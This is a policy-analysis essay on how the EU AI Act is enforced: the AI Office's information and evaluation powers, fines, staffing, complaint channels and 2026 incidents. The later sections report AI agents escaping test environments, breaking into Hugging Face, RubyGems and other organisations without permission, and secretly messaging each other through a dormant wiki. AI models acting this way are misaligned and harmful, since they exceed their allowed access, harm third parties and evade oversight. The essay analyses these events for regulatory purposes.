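Evidence about smaller developers comes mostly from Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can share a model. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the platform for mentions of the AI Act, covering more than 4.2 million descriptive pages for models, datasets and applications, about a million discussions, and more than 70 million records of changes. The search included repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. Two people classified every match by hand and agreed on 96 per cent.

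After removing false matches, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had 1,394 pages that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Four-fifths of these contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. Typically, the owner said in a sentence or two that the model complied, or told European users that the law applied to their use of it. The researchers conclude that such statements focus more on who is responsible for compliance than on how anyone achieves it. A reader therefore can't tell whether a claim of compliance is true.

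A few owners argued that the Act did not apply to them. At least one misread the law, treating the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 operations as a fixed limit in the Act itself. Users evidently do little to police compliance. They reported alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three.

The low count doesn't justify as much alarm as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues express. They see a large gap between what people publish on the platform and what they document, and call for immediate action. But the search could find only pages that name the Act, so it would miss good documentation that doesn't mention it. Many of the platform's three million models are also probably too narrow or too small to count as general-purpose, and someone who lightly adapts another company's model doesn't become its provider.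 The content of the statements is better evidence than their number, because the owners who wrote them had the Act in mind and still explained very little.

According to one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, announced that they had retired two old versions, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. The law had an effect, though not the one its supporters usually describe. A company can meet a duty to document a model by withdrawing it, which leaves the public with no more information than before.

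### What companies would have published anyway

Much of this material would exist without the laws, since leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on their models. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and cases, reproduces the findings of California's SB 53, in which the legislature said that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. The legislature objected that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

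Counting documents after a law takes effect will therefore overstate what the law achieved. Suppose the share of developers publishing risk tests rises by 30 percentage points among those the law covers, from 40 per cent before it to 70 per cent afterwards. If the share also rises from 20 to 35 per cent among developers the law doesn't cover, some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting those 15 points leaves 15 that the law might have caused.

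Comparing disclosure before and after a law can also understate the law's effect. Some companies were already disclosing less each year when the duties began. If a developer's index score would have fallen from 41 to 35 without a law but instead stays at 41, the comparison shows no effect, even though the law prevented a six-point drop. Supporters of mandatory disclosure could reasonably call that a success, since they argue partly that voluntary openness doesn't last.

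The strength of the evidence for the law's effect depends on what changed, at which companies and when. A new report from Anthropic or OpenAI is weak evidence because both published risk results before the duties began. A first set of risk results from xAI shortly after a deadline would be much stronger. By this standard, there is some evidence that the laws have shaped what the leading companies write. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks became fuller as the deadlines approached, and Google's addition on manipulation followed the Code. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a justification within 30 days of any material update, in language that Zhu found almost identical to California's statute. All of these are changes to documents.

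The training summaries allow a cleaner comparison because the leading developers had previously disclosed so little about their data. Those developers' summaries were missing in January 2026, which suggests that the legal duty alone had very little effect on the largest companies. The four summaries that did appear are weak evidence that the law increased disclosure, since developers such as Hugging Face and the Swiss initiative already favoured openness and might have published similar details anyway.

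A better comparison group would be hard to find, because almost every leading developer sells in Europe and is therefore covered by the Act. Researchers could instead compare different subjects within the same company. For example, the Act requires Google to publish information about its training data but not about its water use. If Google starts to publish more about its training data only, the law is a likely cause. If it publishes more about both, the company has probably just become more open. The 2025 index has indicators on both subjects, and the team matched those on training data to the Commission's template. The team could make this comparison in the next edition if it keeps the indicators on both subjects unchanged.

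## Whether regulators can check what they are told

Developers send their most detailed safety documents to the AI Office in confidence, so almost nobody else can check whether they are accurate. The Office can demand further information and examine the model itself, and the Commission can order changes and fine a company that refuses. These powers are enough for the Office to verify much of what a developer reports, but it is less clear that it has enough staff to use them.

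The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers this an advantage over EU data protection law, where enforcement is split among 27 national authorities, some short of staff. A single office can hold every developer to the same standard, but if it falls behind, no other regulator can take over.

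### From a request to a withdrawal

The Office usually starts informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where those discussions aren't enough. A conversation between engineers can clear up a misunderstanding far faster than a legal procedure can. But outsiders don't see the questions or the answers, so they can't tell whether a company is cooperating or stalling.

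Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and officials suspect that the test was too easy. If discussions with the developer don't settle the matter, the Commission can use four formal powers.

The European Commission can begin checking a company's claims by requesting information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. A request can cover the documents the Act requires and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance, so officials could ask for every prompt used in a company's test of its model. They must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible for any errors in it.

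If the prompts look easy, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks from one of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run harder tests and request access to the model, including its source code.

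The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's parameters, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that the developer can't slow the testers down. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

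Officials with employee-level access could avoid some of the limits that outside researchers face. They could test a version of the model without safeguards and examine the security of the servers. To check a description of the training data, they would still have to compare it with the company's records.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it can't use that power if it can't carry out evaluations. Withdrawal doesn't require an evaluation, but the Commission would struggle to show that such a drastic step was "necessary and appropriate" without good evidence. If a developer offers to reduce the risk voluntarily,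 the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

Fines come under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies to four kinds of conduct:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
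- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

To fine a company, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. A developer may well have replaced the model several times before it pays a fine.

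The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU rules come to a power to stop a release. A company might challenge the power in court, because it appears in the procedural rules and not in the four articles of the Act that the Commission would otherwise rely on.

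The Office also has wider powers over finished AI systems, such as chatbots, than over the models inside them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems the Office supervises and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models. Interviews would be especially useful for finding out whether a company follows its safety framework. The Office may still be able to get some of this information, because it also supervises chatbots that developers build on their own models.

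### Can a company ignore a "simple" request?

Commentators disagree about what happens to a company that doesn't answer a request for information. The confusion comes from the wording of the requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office titled its first formal letters to developers of general-purpose models "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, the recipient of a "simple" request may decline to answer it.

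The AI Act does allow requests of this kind, but for AI systems. *Article 75a*, added in 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Office use certain powers over these systems "by simple request or by decision". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer.

Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction. It requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Neither article has an exception for simple requests, so the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 91, and the title of the letter shouldn't matter. Mondaq and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reach the same conclusion.

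A company might claim that it had no fair warning of fines for silence, because Article 91 only requires the letter to mention fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The argument is weak, because the duty to answer and the fine for not answering are both in the Act. The required warning is also closer to the one for a binding decision about an AI system. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the letter must mention fines for incomplete answers only if the Office makes its request by decision. Still, the Commission could avoid the dispute by choosing a different title.

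Several guides also give the wrong maximum fine. The official text of Article 101 sets a single cap of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for all four kinds of conduct. INNOQ's *Article 100*, an online summary, gives 7 per cent for withholding information about general-purpose models. That percentage applies to the AI practices the Act bans outright, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide, correctly states. Christoph's figure for refusing information or access is too low, at 1 per cent or €7.5 million. The Act sets a maximum of that size for misleading authorities about AI systems.

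The difference affects a company's incentive to hand over evidence. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion has evidence that it broke the rules. If the fine for refusing to hand it over were capped at 1 per cent of turnover, the company could refuse and risk a fine of up to $200 million, instead of up to $600 million for the breach itself. Under the actual text, the maximum fine for refusing is also $600 million.

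### How many people can do the checking

The Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July 2026. Two days later, a Commission official gave a count of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The 36 people and the safety team of 38 are probably the same unit, counted at different times or in different ways.

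The CSIS count from May 2026 implies about 18 models above the threshold for systemic risk, so a unit of 36 would have two people for each model. They would have to read the Model Report with its evaluation results, follow updates at least every six months and deal with any incidents. The developer might have hundreds of engineers working on the same model. Developers often release closely related models, which saves the Office some work, but it also has to supervise the many less capable general-purpose models.

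Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The Office's safety and compliance teams have 72 people between them; its total of 145 includes four other teams. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of the recommended minimum.

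Pour Demain also judged the Office's projected budget inadequate. The July 2026 amendments to the Act added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Some of the new staff may therefore end up checking chatbot labels rather than safety reports.

The number of staff matters less if they are very good. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and his job includes supporting model testing and evaluation. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission.

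Besides answering officials' questions, the panel can ask the Commission to send a developer a formal request for information the panel needs for its own work. It can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which gives the Office a reason to evaluate the model. This is a useful safeguard against an office that is too busy or too cautious to notice a danger. But the Commission doesn't have to send the request, and the Office doesn't have to evaluate the model.

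### Complaints and whistleblowers

A small office can learn a lot from people who already know where the problems are. By August 2026 the Office had opened three channels for them, each for a different group:

| Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Violations by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
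| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Violations by the model's developer |

The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for checking safety reports, because an employee can reveal that the company knew of a danger and left it out of the report. The Office promises confidentiality, but that may not protect someone on a small team. If only four people saw a test result, the company can easily work out who might have reported it.

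Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about breaches of any duty in Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry, though a complaint doesn't establish that the developer broke the law. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing them without a fine. These companies are well placed to notice poor documentation because they have to use it. They are less likely to know about the developer's tests for weapons risks, and some may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

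The general complaint tool is narrower than its name suggests, because the Commission describes it as covering AI systems and doesn't mention the models beneath them. A researcher can use it to report a fault in a chatbot that the Office supervises, and that complaint could still lead officials to the chatbot's model. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* adds that the channels don't replace national ones, so a person with a complaint must first work out which authority is responsible.

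### Britain and California

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body within the government, has skilled testers but no comparable legal powers. It tests advanced models with developers' cooperation, and it can't compel a company to hand over a model or fine one that refuses. Like the American testing agreements, this arrangement may make companies more willing to cooperate, but they can withdraw when they expect an embarrassing result, which is when the AI Office's right to demand access would be most useful.

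The AI Office and the British institute can help each other. Christoph notes that the EU and the UK belong to an international network, along with the United States, Japan and South Korea, that is working on shared methods for evaluating models. If the British institute develops a better test for cyberattack skills, the AI Office could use it on a model even if the developer is reluctant.

California gives the authorities that apply SB 53 much less power to check what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the attorney general can take a developer to court, but the law created no dedicated regulator. Even supporters such as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still has to develop its ability to evaluate models. For now, officials can detect a late report more easily than an inaccurate one.

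### What a fine deters

A company weighing whether to break a rule might compare what it would gain with the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = fine × chance of having to pay it

For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 0.005 per cent of turnover, roughly what the company takes in every 26 minutes. The table shows the expected penalty for a single violation if each authority imposes its maximum.

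| Chance of having to pay | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 million | $10,000 |
| 10% | $60 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | $300 million | $500,000 |

Suppose that releasing a model a month early, without finishing the required tests, would earn the developer an extra $30 million. In the EU, the expected penalty exceeds this gain if the chance that the developer is fined is above 5 per cent (30 ÷ 600). In California, the penalty for one violation would be less than the gain even if the developer were sure to pay it, so the state would have to prove more than 30 separate violations to make the early release unprofitable.

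The calculation overstates the deterrent because it assumes the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, $60 million, releasing early would still be worthwhile unless the chance of paying exceeded 50 per cent. The developer pays only if the Office notices the breach, proves it and imposes a fine that survives in court. If the chances of these three steps are 30, 60 and 50 per cent, the overall chance of paying is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5).

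More staff could raise all three of those numbers, none of which would rise with a higher maximum fine. On these figures, doubling the chance of noticing a breach would deter a company as much as doubling the fine. The Office would also learn about more of the dangerous models while they were still in use, which a larger fine can't achieve.

Companies have other reasons to avoid a confrontation. If our imagined developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, a three-month withdrawal would cost it about $1 billion in sales, more than the largest possible fine. A public finding that it misled a regulator could also worry customers, investors and courts elsewhere. But the threat of withdrawal is credible only if the Commission is willing to take a popular product away from European users, and the American government may object. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing"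 American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital platforms.

For smaller developers, the fixed amount of €15 million matters more than the percentage, because it exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any company with less than €500 million in annual sales. A start-up with sales of €50 million could face a fine of 30 per cent of its turnover, although the proportionality requirement makes that unlikely for a minor breach.

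### Hiring evaluators and choosing cases

Defenders of the AI Office can reply that it doesn't need to match the developers' workforce. Tax authorities don't audit every return, and the Office can hire outside specialists for the cases it examines. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can keep a standing list of approved experts and appoint them without a new selection process. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Hiring a cybersecurity firm to test one model for six weeks is cheaper than employing a specialist in every kind of risk all year.

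Few people are suitable, though. Christoph thinks the shortage of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models is even worse than the shortage of staff at the Office. The rules on independence narrow the choice further, because before the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts that person has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The Code of Practice encourages developers to hire outside evaluators, so the firms with the most experience of testing advanced models may be the ones whose independence is hardest to establish.

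The Office can't contract out all of the work either. Its staff have to decide which claims look doubtful, tell the evaluators what to test and judge whether the results amount to a breach. If the company appeals, officials also have to defend the decision in court.

The Office can reduce that work by choosing its cases carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which scored developers' safety frameworks, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She suggested it might start with cyber risks, but said it should not neglect biological risks and loss of control just because neither has yet produced a visible warning. If the Office assigned 30 of its 36 evaluation staff to five developers, each developer would have a team of six, enough to read a report closely and rerun some of its tests.

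A company that knows it isn't on the list may become careless, so it would help to choose a few other cases at random. Suppose the Office drew four of the 18 most capable models by lottery each year and examined them. A developer with one of the 18 would have a 22 per cent chance of selection, and a developer with three would have a 55 per cent chance of having at least one selected. Both figures are well above the 5 per cent in the early-release example, though selection is only the first step towards a fine.

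Under the Act, the Commission can request documents whenever it needs them to assess compliance, so a lottery for document checks should be fairly easy to justify. Testing a model requires one of the two legal grounds, and a developer might object that a random draw is neither. The Office could answer that it is investigating systemic risks, which the Act allows for any model in this group, or it could start with the documents and test the model only if they leave doubts. The second approach would be slower, but it would reserve the scarce evaluators for reports that officials already have reason to question.

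## What EU enforcement has shown since August 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office seems to have used only the mildest one, requesting information. It wrote to developers around the world in late August 2026. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December there was no sign of a fine or a binding order, and Mätzler was still examining the August letters for clues to what the Office expects. Companies have answered the letters, but there is no public evidence that any company changed a safeguard or a release decision as a result.

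### The cooperative year

Throughout the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Developers gave the office information, and its staff tried to improve how developers assessed and reduced systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, saw this first-hand and calls the approach "very cooperative". The Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and it planned to continue in much the same way.

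During that year, the Office's access to models depended on what each company offered. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered to let the Commission examine its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, but still couldn't say whether it would get access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

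A regulator in this position will tend to know least about the companies that are slowest to cooperate. Anthropic may have had legitimate security reasons for being slow, since access to such a model is worth stealing and a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no details of how officials would protect it. But the episode shows that the Office still lacked reliable access to the models it most wanted to see after a year of good relations.

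### The summer incidents

The first big test of the reporting duty came just before the Commission gained the power to issue fines. In mid-July 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) running on two OpenAI models left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission during tests.

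Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

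The officials are more likely to be right about the timing, because they were in contact with the companies and Benifei might not have known about a confidential notice. But if one of the Act's main negotiators couldn't tell that the developer had informed the regulator, confidentiality leaves ordinary citizens little chance of knowing whether the reporting duty works.

It's also unclear how much the duty helped. Both companies published accounts of the incidents, so the Office would have learned the basic facts anyway, although Fortune (2026) later noted that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose events of this kind. The Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology firms, pointed out that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. A developer gains little by staying silent once its victim has noticed. The duty probably gave officials earlier notice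 and a reason to ask for more information. Its benefit would be clearer in a case that only the developer had noticed.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the confusion.

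The requests covered two subjects. One set of questions dealt with the safety and security of models:

- how the developer protects its models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- how it uses independent outside evaluators;
- how it monitors a model once customers are using it.

The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). That question closely fits the summer incidents, and a good answer would need to include evidence. A developer's claim that its test environment is sealed would be more convincing if the developer also described which internet connections remain open and how often its staff have tried to break out.

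The Office sent the other set of questions to companies that, according to Mondaq, had not published a detailed summary of their training content or joined the Office's informal dialogues. It asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Reports differ on how many companies received each set. According to Mondaq, more than 30 received the questions on training content. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects. AFP's figure is probably more reliable because it came from the Commission on 1 September. Mätzler's description suggests another possibility, that all recipients got a common set of questions and developers of models with systemic risk got extra ones about Article 55.

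The safety questions can't have gone to many companies, because CSIS counted only about 18 models above the systemic-risk threshold, and several of the largest developers have more than one of them. The Office's small evaluation unit would struggle to check 30 sets of safety answers but could manage a dozen or fewer.

The requests show that the Office was willing to use a formal power on large foreign companies within about three weeks of getting it. They also suggest that the cooperative year had failed with a sizeable group of developers, who had left the Act's one mandatory public document unpublished for up to a year and had not informally explained why. A request does not establish that a company broke the law. Some of the companies may have had only older models, whose summaries are not yet due, or may have believed that the rules didn't apply to them.

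### Missing reports in September

In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, making roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident. A week later, other researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information. The company could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

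The table shows how each case came to light and what is known about reports to the AI Office.

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion | Yes |
| Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic informed the Commission, but the form is unclear |
| German-language wiki | Outside researchers found it | Accounts conflict |
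| RubyGems | Outside researchers found it | None by 18 September |

Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident, and the disagreement is hard to resolve. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that Regnier had confirmed a filing but refused to say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets may have relied on the same remarks by Regnier, who warned developers that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". OpenAI may also have filed only after journalists had the story. Neither account suggests that the Office learned of the wiki from OpenAI before outsiders discovered it.

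If OpenAI filed a report in September, it could easily have missed even the Code's longest deadline of 15 days, because, according to Reuters, its leaders had known about the wiki episode for weeks before the company said anything publicly. But the deadlines apply only to serious incidents, and The Next Web points out that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm from the episode, so there may have been no deadline to miss.

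This gap in the law is a problem because a regulator could learn about weaknesses from harmless escapes before those weaknesses cause damage. An agent that escapes a test and posts on an abandoned website may be using the same weakness as one that later breaks into a hospital's computer systems. If the developer reports only the second escape, the Office loses its best chance to prevent it.

OpenAI has some excuse for not reporting. It said in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", its term for models acting in ways nobody intended (Euronews, 2026). Euractiv agrees that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. A cautious company could still have reported both cases and let the Office decide whether they qualified.

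The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, but announced no penalty. The incident happened in May, before the Commission could impose fines, and the Commission might struggle to show that OpenAI had a duty to report it. Even so, the lack of a formal response gives other developers little reason to report borderline cases.

### From general questions to specific ones

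On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its independent scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The agenda also included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The same day, the Rhein-Zeitung (2026) published a report by the dpa news agency in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had received requests. Several Chinese companies had also received them.

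The story became more confusing on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer incidents. Constantin, summarising that report, adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and so sent its requests. A reader would conclude that the requests asked about the incidents.

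But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents only on the previous Friday, 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she describes the earlier requests as more general, covering the companies' safeguards, use of outside experts and monitoring of released models. The companies had answered those requests, and the Office was still analysing the replies.

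Both accounts can be true if the incidents influenced the Office's August questions, and if those questions were about safeguards while the November ones were about the incidents themselves. In that case, Euronews was right to connect the first requests with the incidents, but the Office was "investigating" only in the everyday sense of the word. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission could still open investigations.

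To explain the second round, she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Office, as the law requires, but that officials still had no overall picture. They wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The Office had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

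Failing to report escapes and failing to notice them are different problems. Suppose a developer's agents escape from tests ten times in a year, and the developer notices seven and considers four of those serious enough to report. A request for a complete list could raise the number the Office knows about from four to seven, but it can't reveal the three the developer didn't notice. Finding those requires better monitoring inside the company, or outsiders like the researchers who found the wiki. The August questions about monitoring may not help much, since they concerned models already on the market and the escapes happened during tests.

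### Whether the Act covers a model still being tested

The Office's next steps may depend on whether the Act applies to a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but ended up on somebody else's computers. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, as MLex (2026) explains, but the exemption does not cover testing in the real world. It is unclear from the text which rule applies to such a test, and no court has settled the question.

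Lawyers who read the Act narrowly can point to its structure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Several of the Commission's strongest powers fit this description, such as ordering a company to withdraw or recall a model, which makes little sense if the company has never released it. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply before release.

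The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include every internal test. Parts of the Act support this. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release, and Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that these provisions concern models intended for the market, not a research model that the company never intends to sell.

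According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official later took an intermediate position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that the duties apply from the start of training. The table applies the three readings to some simple cases.

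| Case | Only released models count | The Act applies once an escape affects the EU market | Duties run from the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model harms a European customer | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model escapes and attacks a European company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model escapes and attacks a company that has no effect on the EU market | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
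| A developer tests an unreleased model in a badly sealed environment, but it doesn't escape | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last case matters most for reducing risk because it is the only one in which officials could act before anything goes wrong. Under the official's reading, a developer's duty to contain a model would begin only after containment had failed. The third case also matters. Punto Informatico mentions agents that attacked Australian and American websites, and a weakness that lets a model reach those sites could just as easily let it reach European ones.

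The exception for real-world testing could narrow the gap. The Commission might argue that any test connected to real computers is a real-world test, whatever the developer intended. The developer would probably reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, and that it had tried to keep this test closed. Gori compares this with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it. The second approach seems better for safety, because a developer could truthfully say it didn't want the incident even if it had done nothing to contain the test.

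The Hugging Face case may be easier than later ones. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, and the Digital SME Alliance argues that OpenAI's duties under the Act therefore applied. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, so the company could dispute how far those duties went. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. On a narrow reading of the Act, an escape by an agent running only on unreleased models could fall outside the law.

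Lawmakers could remove the doubt by amending the exemption, and MLex reports that some politicians and lawyers have raised the idea. Benifei told Soares that the Office already has the legal powers it needs, including the power to access models, but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He may be right about released models. But a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to report what happens in its tests, so a clearer text would be useful even if the Commission's reading is correct.

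### What the companies changed, and why

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the work on its most advanced models for two weeks, strengthened security and monitored its models more strictly, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). This is the most substantial change that followed the incidents, but the formal requests can't have caused it, because the OECD entry dates from 19 August, five days before the first of them. The threat of fines, which had existed since 2 August, might have contributed, though OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop and look for the fault after its agents attacked another firm.

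It is harder to tell whether EU enforcement led to OpenAI's new policy on reporting misalignment. The company promised the policy on 5 September, when it confirmed the wiki incident that outside researchers had uncovered. Regnier's warning about incident reports became public two days later. OpenAI published the policy on 16 September, along with other previously undisclosed cases. This order of events suggests that exposure by researchers and journalists was the main cause. EU officials may have influenced the details, since OpenAI said it was working with several government agencies.

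A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the Commission was discussing planned changes in "alignment and control techniques" with OpenAI and other leading developers, and assessing their recent improvements. Those discussions could have affected what the companies did, but they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check. To demonstrate an effect, the Commission could publish an anonymised example of a safeguard that a developer added after questions from officials.

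Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who assessed the training summaries, told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools but are limited because a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He would rather see regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made by signing the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to specify what they might demand, possibly including a restriction on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems. Such an order would change a test directly, whereas a request for information can lead to change only if someone acts on the answer.

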